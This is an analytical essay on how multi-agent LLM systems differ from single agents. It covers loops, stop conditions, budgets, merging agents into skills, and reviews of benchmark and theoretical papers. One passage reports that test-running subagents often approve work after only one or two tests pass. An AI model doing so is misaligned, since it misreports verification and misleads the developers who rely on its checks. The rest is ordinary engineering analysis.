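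Piriyakulkij and colleagues compare subagents with options. They recommend that a package's description specify what input the subagent expects and what output it will return. In their comparison, the input specification corresponds to an option's initiation set, because it defines when a call is appropriate. The instruction file corresponds to the policy, and the output specification to the termination condition.

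The first two matches are close. The third is looser, because an output specification describes what the subagent should return, while a termination condition determines when it stops. A querying subagent told to return monthly sales for every region could still stop after finding two regions, because any reply without a tool call ends the loop. A developer could make the specification work as a termination condition by having the harness check the output before accepting it.

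The comparison also shows that "skill" is an unfortunate name. In reinforcement learning, a skill is a policy that runs for some time after a higher-level controller calls it. Calling an agent skill, as the paper points out, only loads a recipe. A subagent is much closer to a skill in the reinforcement learning sense.

If an option is part of one agent, it is reasonable to describe build C as one agent with three options for querying, drafting and emailing. But a subagent works in a private context that the main agent neither reads nor writes, whereas an option in its basic form, such as the robot's docking policy, reads the same state of the world as the controller that chose it. Someone could cite these private contexts as a reason to count four agents in build C. The mechanics establish that build C has four loops, but not whether each loop should be called an agent.

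### What ends a loop, and which loop it ends

A stop condition may end only one loop, or it may also end everything that loop has started. Two systems with the same diagram can differ in which of these their stop conditions do.

A loop usually ends when the model gives a final answer, but the harness can keep it running. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example script that runs whenever the model tries to finish a coding job. If the software's tests fail, the script blocks the ending, and Claude Code adds the reason to the conversation as an instruction to keep working. The script doesn't block twice in a row, because otherwise a test that the model couldn't fix would keep the loop running forever. A similar script in the sales system could keep the job running until the history contained a confirmation from the mail server. When a developer attaches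 such a script to a subagent's definition, it applies to the end of that subagent's loop and not to the main loop.

A final answer doesn't always mean the task succeeded. Anthropic's agent toolkit separately reports why the model stopped generating text, and Anthropic lists refusal among the common reasons. A harness that checks only that there are no tool calls could treat a refusal as a finished report.

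In Anthropic's toolkit, a main loop that reaches its step limit ends with an error. When a Claude Code subagent reaches its limit, according to Anthropic, Claude Code marks the subagent's output as partial and returns it, and the main loop can then resume the subagent with its history intact. If the drafting subagent ran out of turns after writing up two regions, the main loop could resume it, write the rest itself or send an incomplete report.

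A time limit on one step of a parent agent's loop can act as a stop condition for a subagent's entire loop. OpenHands, the harness that Piriyakulkij and colleagues used, gives many of its tools five minutes to return a result, which is ample for a database query. But the paper's subagents also ran as tools in the harness, so the same limit would have cut off any that worked for longer. The researchers raised it to two hours.

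A budget usually covers more than one loop. In Anthropic's toolkit, every subagent's spending counts towards the cap the developer sets for the main run. Anthropic says that when the total reaches the cap, no new subagent can start and the harness stops any still running in the background. The harness checks the total only after a model's response arrives, so the final bill can exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever the subagents spend before they stop. If build C ran under such a budget, each of its four loops would have its own final answer, but all four would share one spending limit. Counting one agent per stop condition would therefore be a poor rule, because it would give four agents if the stop condition were the final answer and one if it were the budget.

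The two kinds of cap also behave differently when a user sends several messages. If a message is waiting when a turn limit ends work on the previous one, the toolkit restarts the turn count for the new message but keeps adding to the same spending total.

Finally, in Claude Code, the user or Claude can stop a subagent's loop from outside. If Claude stopped the subagent, Claude can restart it by sending it a message. If the user stopped it, Claude Code refuses Claude's message and reports that the agent was cancelled, though the user can still restart it. The user's stop therefore overrides the parent loop, but it applies only to the subagent the user selected.

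When a child loop stops, the parent normally continues. It receives the child's last message as the result of a tool call, or a notice of failure. In Claude Code, if a server error interrupts a subagent the parent was waiting for, the parent gets any text the subagent had already produced, with a note that the work is incomplete. A failed query therefore doesn't have to end the sales job. In a single loop, or after a handoff, there is no parent to receive the error and try something else, although a developer can write code that retries.

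A parent that waits for its child cannot finish before it. But Claude Code now starts subagents in the background by default, and up to 20 can run at once under the default limit, so systems no longer always have one idle parent and one working child. Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. In an interactive terminal session, a subagent that has started others waits for their results before it finishes.

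A developer using Anthropic's toolkit can turn off the feature that makes these subagents wait. Suppose the drafting subagent then starts another subagent to check its arithmetic and finishes before the checker does. The checker keeps running and sends its report to the main conversation, which did not request it. A stage within a single loop cannot continue after that loop stops, whatever tools it has, so the checker must have a separate loop with its own ending.

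### When "agent" means a prompt with tools

Many developers would still say that build B has three agents, and the documentation they work from supports this. In Claude Code, a custom agent is a text file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the fields the file may contain, of which only the name and description are required. The tool list, model and turn limit are optional, and an agent whose file lists no tools inherits those of the main conversation. Claude Code identifies agents by name, so if two files in the same directory use the same name, it loads only one. Even in this sense of the word, therefore, an agent doesn't need its own tools.

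Claude can call the agent defined in a file as a subagent, which starts a second loop, or a user can start the whole session with the `--agent` option, which gives the main loop the same file's prompt, tool restrictions and model. "The code-reviewer agent" may therefore refer to a child loop, to the main loop or, when nothing is running, to the file itself.

LangChain's vocabulary is looser still. Runkle acknowledges that an agent with skills is technically a single agent but calls the design, "perhaps controversially", a "quasi-multi-agent architecture", because skills let the agent take on specialised roles and let different teams maintain different parts, much as separate agents would. This is a fair description for a company deciding who looks after which prompt. If the finance team owns the querying instructions and the communications team owns the emailing instructions, each team has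 its own part to maintain, whether or not the program has two loops. The description is less helpful to someone investigating an accident, who might look for several histories when there is only one.

LangChain's subagents and handoffs also differ from their counterparts elsewhere in what carries over from earlier interactions. In the pattern that Runkle describes, subagents do not remember earlier interactions, whereas Claude Code can resume most of its subagents with their full history. A LangChain handoff changes a stored value that determines which agent is active, and that value persists between messages. The emailing agent would therefore still be active after the March report had gone out and the first loop had ended. If a manager then wrote "now do April", the message would go to an agent with no query tool, and the job would fail unless the developer had given that agent a way to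 transfer control back.

OpenAI's toolkit is the clearest example of how a separate agent may or may not have its own control loop. A developer can define a report writer once and connect it to the rest of the system in two ways. OpenAI recommends a handoff when the specialist should take over the next response. The report writer then continues the existing loop, normally with the whole history, and can end the job itself. The main agent can instead call the report writer as a tool, which OpenAI recommends when the main agent should remain responsible for the final answer. In that case, the report writer runs in its own loop and returns a result.

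Both programs define the report writer identically, down to its list of tools. A reader can count it as one agent in OpenAI's sense from that definition alone, but has to look at the code that calls it to find out whether it has its own loop.

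## When can one agent do exactly what several agents do?

Suppose one developer runs the querying, drafting and emailing prompts as three agents that all read the same transcript, while another swaps the same prompts in and out of one conversation, as in build B. If both use the same model, the two systems can behave identically. Two papers from January 2026 give conditions under which one agent can replace several. Both compare the systems' outputs, so they can show whether extra agents change the result, but not whether those agents exist.

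### Replaying a workflow in one conversation

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* deals with workflows whose agents share a base model, b, and differ only in their prompts, tools and positions. At step t, a routing rule reads the history so far, hₜ₋₁, and picks agent i. The model receives that agent's prompt pᵢ together with the history and writes a message mₜ:

mₜ ~ b(· | pᵢ, hₜ₋₁)

The expression on the right gives the model's probabilities for possible messages, and everything after the bar is text the model can read. Adding the message and any tool result to the history then gives hₜ.

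The single-agent version keeps one conversation and, at each step, inserts the prompt that the routing rule selects. Xu and colleagues prove that this version gives every transcript the same probability as the original workflow under three conditions. A tool must have the same effect whenever it receives the same input. The routing rule must depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs. The model must either choose its words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most likely one, or use the same random numbers in both versions.

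The proof is by induction, showing that the two versions start out the same and that each step keeps them the same. In the sales job, both histories at first contain only the manager's request, so the routing rule picks the querying prompt in both versions. Both versions use the same model, and because models are stateless, its probabilities for the next message depend only on the prompt and the history, which are identical. The same query returns the same rows from the database, so the two histories still match after the first step. The same argument applies to drafting, emailing and any later step.

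The condition on randomness is stricter than necessary, because the two versions need shared random numbers only if their transcripts must match word for word. If each version samples its words independently, their transcripts will usually differ, just as two runs of one workflow do, but any given transcript has the same probability in both versions.

The proposition also assumes that every agent reads the same history hₜ₋₁, which is more important than the three conditions but not listed among them. The paper's cost formula allows agents to have different contexts, but the proof does not cover that case.

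The program that Xu and colleagues tested also departs from the proof. It doesn't replace one prompt with the next. It adds each new prompt to the end of the conversation, as if a user had typed it, and leaves the earlier prompts in place. If x is the manager's request, m₁ the database query and r₁ the rows, the model's probabilities at the drafting step are:

In the proof: b(· | p_draft, x, m₁, r₁)

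In the program: b(· | x, p_query, m₁, r₁, p_draft)

An extra prompt and a different order can both change what a model writes, so the proof does not guarantee that the program will match the original workflow. Adding prompts at the end does save computation, because a provider can store the results of processing a conversation and reuse them on the next call if the beginning of the text stays the same. A new prompt at the start would force the model to process everything again. The program that matches the workflow exactly is therefore different from the one that saves computation.

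### Compiling agents into skills

Li considers a different replacement, in which a developer "compiles" a multi-agent system into one agent with a library of skills. Each agent's instructions become one or more skills, and the remaining agent selects among them. For every task x, the compiled system has to give each output y the same probability as the original:

P_several(y | x) = P_one(y | x)

According to Li, several agents can be compiled into one if and only if their communication can be put in sequence without losing information, their outputs depend only on a shared history and not on private state, and they all use the same model. Li says compilation fails when agents sample answers independently in parallel, hold private information, have opposed objectives or run on different models.

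Formally, the sequence condition requires an ordering of the agents in which every line of communication points forward. No such ordering exists for a writer and a critic who pass a draft back and forth, because they communicate in both directions, yet Li lists the writer-critic loop as compilable. The loop meets the condition if we order turns (first draft, first comments, second draft, and so on) instead of agents. But the condition then rules out almost nothing, because Li's algorithm for running a multi-agent system lets only one agent act at a time, so its turns are always in sequence.

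Two debaters who take turns in public can also be merged into one agent if they share a model and can read everything said so far. This undermines Li's claim that debate is not compilable. The debaters communicate in the same pattern as the writer and the critic, so a harness can alternate their prompts in one conversation, and the induction above applies. Their opposed objectives are only different instructions in the two prompts. If each side kept private notes, the notes, rather than the debate itself, would be the obstacle to merging. The debate would also change if both prompts stayed in the context, because the model could read one side's instructions while arguing for the other.

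Parallel sampling is also a case of private state. Suppose a system asks for two answers and keeps the better one. With separate contexts, the probability of the second answer is b(y₂ | x). In a single conversation it is b(y₂ | x, y₁), because the context includes the first answer. The two calls don't have to run at the same time. Even if they were an hour apart, the answers would be independent as long as the second context left out the first answer.

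Li gives no proof of the "if and only if". The "if" half holds when the selector copies the original routing rule and each skill runs with only its own instructions in context, but that setup is the same as the prompt-swapping version. The "if" half does not follow for an agent that picks its own skills while the instructions for earlier ones remain in its context. The "only if" half is false as stated. For example, the last agent in a pipeline might run on another vendor's model and always reply "done". One model could do that agent's job too, so the system is compilable even though its models differ. The three conditions work better as a checklist of places where merging agents might change the output.

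### A reviewer who sees only the draft

Private state is the most useful item on that checklist, and a small example shows why. Suppose the company adds a review step to its sales reports. An author receives the task x, works through some reasoning z, and writes a draft d. A reviewer with the prompt p_R then gives a verdict v, which is to approve or reject the draft. If the reviewer is blind to everything but the draft, the verdict comes from:

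v ~ b(· | p_R, d)

If the author and the reviewer share one conversation, it comes from:

v ~ b(· | p_R, x, z, d)

The two are equal only if the model would reach the same verdict from the draft alone as it would from the draft, the task and the reasoning together, and usually it wouldn't.

Suppose the draft reports that March sales rose by 12%. In half of the runs that produce this draft, the author had figures for every region. In the other half, the northern region's figures were missing, and the author assumed they matched February's without saying so in the draft. The blind reviewer sees the same text in both cases, so it must approve both groups at the same rate, say 90%. A reviewer who can also read the author's reasoning might approve 95% of the drafts based on complete figures and 15% of those based on the assumption. Merging the contexts then lowers the overall approval rate from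 90% to 55%, even though the model, the prompts and the draft are the same.

In this case the extra information helps, but it could also do harm. A confident but mistaken argument from the author might persuade a reviewer who would have caught the error from the draft alone. Even if the two effects cancelled out and the overall approval rates were equal, the systems would still differ, because the verdict in the merged conversation, unlike the blind reviewer's, can depend on how the author arrived at the draft.

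Telling the model to ignore the reasoning z would not restore the blind review, because the model would still read z. Exact blind review requires a separate context, which the harness can create by calling the same model again with only the reviewer's prompt and the draft.

This suggests counting two parts of a system as separate agents if one holds information that can affect its output and that the other cannot read. By this criterion, build B has one agent, build D has three and build C has four, although the count for build C is less clear if the main agent can open files that its subagents leave on a shared disk. This count can differ from the number of loops. If a handoff filter in build B hid the querying stage's work from the report writer, build B would still have one loop, but it would now have private state and so count as more than one agent.

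### Equal outputs and the number of agents

A proof that one conversation can reproduce three agents does not show that there was only ever one agent. The equality is symmetric, so the three agents also reproduce the conversation, and the proof is as consistent with a count of three as with a count of one.

The proof shows that, under its conditions, dividing work among agents cannot improve the answers. Anyone who credits a better sales report to having three agents therefore has to identify something the proof leaves out, such as a reviewer with a fresh context or a second model. There could still be other reasons to count three agents, such as separate logins or separate teams maintaining the prompts.

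If one agent can't do exactly what a system does, that doesn't prove the system contains several agents. The blind reviewer needs its own context, but a developer could still describe the whole system as one agent with a review step, much as a robot with a docking option is one robot.

### How closely the scores match

Xu and colleagues compared several agents with a single conversation on workflows designed automatically by AFlow, a program other researchers had built, and by their own program, OneFlow. OneFlow starts with a plain call to a model and revises the workflow over 20 rounds. In each round, one model proposes a change to improve performance and another revises the proposal to save money. OneFlow then tests the new workflow on a fifth of the benchmark's questions and scores it as αP − βC, where P is performance, C is cost, and α and β are weights. The resulting workflows tend to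 have fewer agents with longer prompts.

These are the scores, in per cent, with GPT-4o mini as the model that carries out the work:

| Benchmark | AFlow, several agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, several agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
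| MATH (harder mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a single agent matches or slightly exceeds the multi-agent versions. Their results support this for OneFlow, where no score falls, but not for AFlow, where the single agent does worse on four of the six benchmarks and loses 3.7 points on HotpotQA.

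The single conversation is also much cheaper by estimates that assume the provider reuses all the stored processing from earlier turns. On HotpotQA, the estimated cost of AFlow's workflow falls from $1.44 to $0.53. Xu and colleagues also measured running times with Qwen-3 8B, which they could run themselves, and found little time saved. On HumanEval, AFlow's average time fell from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, and OneFlow's rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds.

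The Qwen test also shows that the single conversation was not an exact replay of the original agents' work. Because the history built up from turn to turn, the model read an average of 3,269 input tokens instead of 2,302, including text that the original agents had not seen at the same point. This may be why AFlow's score rose from 86.8% to 90.5% in the single conversation.

Xu and colleagues also ran a small test of workflows that mix GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which no single model can replay exactly. On DROP, the mixture scored 85.5%, better than any GPT-4o mini workflow but below the 87.5% that OneFlow reached with Haiku alone. On HotpotQA, it scored 75.1%, slightly better than every single-model workflow. They caution that the automatic search may not have found the best mixtures.

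Li's experiment merges the agents more drastically. It replaces three or four calls to GPT-4o mini with a single call, in which the model writes a labelled section for each former agent. For GSM8K, for example, the model breaks the problem into steps, solves it and checks the solution, each in its own section. Accuracy went from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA, and stayed at 100% on HumanEval. The single call used about 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time.

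The HumanEval result is weak evidence because Li checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked. When Xu and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on code from the same model, a plain call passed 89.1% of them. Li's single call also has no tools and no loop, so it is hardly an agent by most of the definitions above. Li calls the compilation faithful because the accuracies are close, but Li's definition requires each output to have the same probability in both systems. Close accuracies don't show this, since two systems can both score 92% and fail on different questions.

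Both papers rely mainly on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. A separate team later tested a compiler based on Li's, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 11 data-science datasets (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*). By each dataset's main accuracy measure, the compiled agent did better than the original workflow on five and worse on six. On one set of database questions, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.5%. But the original workflows kept their own set-ups, so these differences could come from the model as much as from merging the agents.

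A fairer comparison is with a plain Sonnet 4.6 agent without compiled instructions. The compiled agent did better on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on four. The same team found that instructions about the order of work could help or hurt on the same problems, depending on which score was used. In one set of causal estimation problems, these instructions improved the choice of statistical method but made the numerical estimates less accurate. None of these papers tests whether a current model gives the same distribution of outputs before and after merging.

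### When one agent has too many skills

Compiling a large system can leave one agent with dozens of skills to choose from. Li gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o between 5 and 200 invented skills, each with a short description, and asked them to pick the right one for a task. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li describes the accuracy A for a library of N skills with this formula:

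A = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted value of κ is about 92 for GPT-4o mini and 84 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, the formula gives an accuracy of about 72% at 50 skills and 45% at 100. This drop is steep but more gradual than Li's comparison to a phase transition suggests.

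Similar descriptions cause many of the errors in choosing a skill. With 20 clearly distinct skills, both models always chose correctly. When the library held ten skills and a lookalike for each, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, since one of Li's example lookalikes for "Calculate Sum" is "Compute Total", which would return the same answer.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on tasks where a skill was known to help. With a library of 202 skills, the pass rate was 21 points lower than with the helpful skills alone. They attribute 14 of those points to the models' choice of skills and 7 to the longer context, though only the 14-point effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of runs in which the models chose no skill rose from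 12% to 38.5%.

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to a benchmark's skill library. Three open-weight models loaded 73.6% of the relevant skills with none added and 27.4% with 1,000 added. But the same models identified 73.9% of the relevant skills in the full library when they only had to name them, in a separate call with no task to carry out. Missing a skill does not always mean failing the task. In a smaller test, the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, while its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

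The library size at which the trouble starts varies. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that most of the decline came by the tenth, with little change afterwards. In *SkillCoach* (2026), one model's choices began to get worse at about 26 irrelevant skills and another's at about 194. Li's figures for κ are therefore a poor guide to what a current model can handle.

Long lists of tools cause similar problems. Song and Wei cite earlier work in which accuracy in choosing a tool fell from above 90% with fewer than 30 candidates to 13.6% with 11,100. This is a practical reason to divide tools into groups, but the groups need not belong to separate agents. Li also tried a two-step menu that a single loop can work through, in which the model picks a category and then a skill within it. In large libraries, the menu raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to about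 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

The separate selection call that Liu and colleagues tested is harder to classify. It is a second agent by the private-state criterion, because its context contains 1,000 descriptions that the working agent never has to read, but it is not an agent by Willison's definition, because it has no tools and stops after one decision.

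## What changes when a task is split between agents?

The proof that one conversation can replace several agents assumes the agents all read the same history. Most multi-agent systems divide the history along with the work, which can change the results. In one set of experiments with matched budgets, splitting a task raised the average score by as much as 81% on one benchmark and lowered it by as much as 70% on another.

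### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also communicate with one another.

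The researchers tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. On each benchmark, every configuration had the same prompts, tools and cap on total loop iterations, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. The table shows each team's change in score relative to the single agent on five of the benchmarks.

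| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
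| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent teams gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. Averaged over all six, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The records of individual runs suggest why financial analysis and planning came out so differently. A financial question splits naturally into parts, so one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and messages between the agents used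 up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent scored above about 45%. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the threshold still holds, current models will have passed it on many more tasks, and fewer tasks will be worth splitting.

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that tasks with many tools suffer most from splitting needs more caution. They base it on a regression that gives a negative coefficient (−0.096) to the number of tools multiplied by "efficiency", which is success divided by the relative number of turns. The negative coefficient means that efficiency is worth less as tools are added. Since single agents had the highest efficiency, this if anything favours teams. Teams also held up fairly well on WorkBench, which had the most tools (16),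 and did worst on PlanCraft, which had four. The paper itself recommends a decentralised team for a task with 16 tools.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's record, not counts of wrong answers. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The 17.2 and 4.4 also did not significantly predict scores once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

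The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of how teams coordinate add very little. The full version is more useful for choosing between designs, since it picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version that uses only the model's ability.

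### Why passing a message cannot add information

There is a general argument for expecting the single agent to win, which Tran and Kiela (2026) set out in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M a message that one agent writes from C and passes to the next. Since M comes only from C, it cannot reveal anything about Y that C does not:

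I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The rule, called the data processing inequality, implies that the lowest possible error rate for someone who reads C is no higher than for someone who reads only M, because the first reader could write M and then do whatever the second would do.

That applies to the best possible reader, but a real model may overlook facts in a long context. Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the degraded context that the model effectively uses. The inequality does not guarantee that I(Y; C̃) is at least as large as I(Y; M), so a model may do better with a good summary than with the full text.

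To test the argument, the researchers gave four models questions that require combining several facts, taken from two benchmarks called FRAMES and MuSiQue. Either a single model call or a team of agents answered, with the same total allowance of "thinking" tokens, the text a model produces before its answer. The researchers tried five kinds of team: agents that followed a plan in sequence, agents that worked on subtasks in parallel, specialists in different roles, debaters, and a group whose answers went to a judge that picked the best one.

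With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500, debate averaged 38.0% and the single agent 39.0%. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

The budgets were not perfectly equal in practice. In a single call, Google's Gemini models produced much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, while a team's several calls produced more visible reasoning than a single call did. That would have helped the teams, so it does not undermine the result. A more serious limit is that the "single agent" was one model call answering a short question, which is very different from a loop that runs tools for an hour.

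Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a broader version in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They describe a multi-agent system as a network in which each agent receives messages, may observe something itself, and passes messages on, with no loops back. Let ℓ be the loss from a wrong decision, and let δ be a rule for deciding on the basis of information H. The lowest expected loss is:

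V(H) = min over δ of E[ℓ(δ(H), Y)]

If agents compress the information H into a message M, then V(M) ≥ V(H), where V is the lowest expected loss a decision maker can achieve with that information. A network of agents that pass such messages therefore cannot outperform a single ideal decision maker who has all the same information.

We can also calculate how much a poor message worsens the receiving agent's predictions. Suppose the querying agent in the sales report system knows which of three regions had falling sales, but tells the drafting agent only that sales fell in one of them. If the three are equally likely, the drafter's best guess is right a third of the time. Ao and colleagues show that under logarithmic loss, a standard way to score probabilities, the expected loss rises by I(Y; H | M), the information about Y (here, the region) that H (what the querying agent knows) contains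 and M (its message) leaves out. Here the increase is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

A network of agents can improve if new information enters from outside. A reviewer can bring in such information by running a test or querying a database, but not by rereading the same draft. However, if the single agent can run the same test, the separate reviewer again has no advantage, so by this reasoning, moving a subtask's tools to a second agent gains nothing over letting the first agent use them.

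The theorem assumes a decision maker that weighs all the evidence perfectly, however much there is. The argument for splitting work between agents depends largely on the fact that language models don't do this.

### Anthropic's research system and its later advice

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a research system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal evaluation. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

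This result is compatible with the theorems because the two systems had different budgets and different information. According to The Decoder, multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens as a standard chat, and Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to using enough tokens on the problem. The subagents presumably also read pages that the single agent never reached, which Ao and colleagues would count as new outside information. The 90.2% figure therefore shows that a larger search found more, but it does not show how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens and enough time.

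Seven months later, Anthropic was advising many developers not to split tasks between agents. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company recommends them in three situations: when irrelevant material from one subtask would clutter the context of the next, when parts of the job can run in parallel, and when specialisation helps a model choose tools or stay focused.

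The first situation most resembles the ledger example below. A customer support agent that looks up an order may add more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to its context before it starts on the technical fault. A subagent can instead read the history and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

The third is the closest Anthropic comes to recommending a separate agent for each set of tools. It lists three warning signs: an agent has too many tools (often 20 or more), its tools come from unrelated fields, or adding a tool makes it worse at tasks it could already do. In its example, a company connects an agent to a customer database, a marketing system and a messaging service. Each has 10 to 15 relevant operations, and a single agent with all of them confuses similar ones. Three specialist agents with fewer operations each avoid this, but an orchestrator has to send each request to the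 right one.

But the same article recommends first trying a search tool, which lets the model look up tools as it needs them instead of reading every description at the start. Anthropic says this can cut token use by up to 85% and improve the model's choice of tools. If search solves the problem, the cause was the length of the tool list, and the single agent can keep all its tools.

Anthropic also advises developers to divide work by the context each task needs rather than by type. An agent that writes a software feature should normally write the tests for it too, because its context includes the reasons for each decision. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

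This advice favours build D, which gives each sales region its own loop, over build C, which has separate subagents for querying, drafting and emailing. Build C splits one job into successive phases, and the drafter may need to know why the query left out certain sales. A querying subagent would still make sense if the database returned thousands of rows and the report needed only twelve totals.

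Anthropic makes an exception for checking finished work. A subagent that runs tests needs the software and the criteria for success, but not the history of how the software was built. Anthropic says the most significant failing of such subagents is approving everything after one or two tests pass, so it recommends explicitly requiring them to run the full set.

### The cost of a long context and the cost of a handoff

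*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reconciles the two sides by dropping the assumption that a language model reads a long context as well as a short one. In the paper's model, an agent working alone makes more mistakes as its context grows. Agents that take over from one another keep their contexts short, but every handoff loses something.

Their example is an agent reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. If a step fails with probability ε, its log-loss is g = −ln(1 − ε). Log-losses can be added across steps, and a job with a total log-loss of G succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ. Suppose that log-loss rises with the length of the context, c, as follows:

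g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

At step t, a single agent's context contains 1,000 + 400t tokens, so its log-loss is 0.007 + 0.002t. Its chance of getting a transaction wrong is about 1% for the first, 5% for the 22nd and 19% for the 100th.

Now suppose that a new agent handles each transaction, starting from the instructions and a 300-token summary. With its own transaction added, its context is always 1,700 tokens long and its log-loss is 0.0105. The handoff costs another 0.02, which makes 0.0305 for every step after the first. The single agent's steps become more costly than this at the 12th transaction, but by then it has built up a lead. For a ledger with L transactions, the totals are:

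Single agent: 0.008L + 0.001L²

New agent for each transaction: 0.0305L − 0.0215

The single agent is still slightly ahead at 21 transactions, with a total of 0.609 against 0.619, but falls behind at 22, with 0.660 against 0.650. The gap then widens because the single agent's total grows with the square of the ledger's length.

Changing agents after every transaction is wasteful, though. For a long ledger, the best number of transactions per agent is roughly √(2h/λk), where h is the handoff cost (0.02), λ is the extra log-loss per token (0.000005) and k is the number of tokens per transaction (400). That comes to about 4.5. With five transactions per agent, the same equations make splitting worthwhile from only eight transactions. These are the resulting chances of getting the whole ledger right:

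| Transactions | Single agent | One transaction per agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

If λ were zero, context length would make no difference, every handoff would be a pure loss, and the single agent would perform better at any length. Tran and Kiela's inequality and Ao and colleagues' theorem describe this case. Anchan and Sen note that when Tran and Kiela deliberately corrupted the context, the team outperformed the single agent once the corruption was heavy enough.

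Anchan and Sen chose the numbers in this example for illustration, but they also tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on computer-generated ledgers. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so an agent needed either the history or a good note. The split system started a new conversation every five transactions. The single agent made errors on 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens, rising to 71% above 36,000. Anchan and Sen separately measured how much a handoff reduced accuracy, then used both measurements to calculate how often each system should succeed on 100 ledgers of each length.

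| Transactions | Single agent: predicted | Single agent: observed | Split: predicted | Split: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude percentage fees because an agent that receives a wrong balance will get the fee wrong even if its arithmetic is right. The split system also got the final balance right more often at every length, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%.

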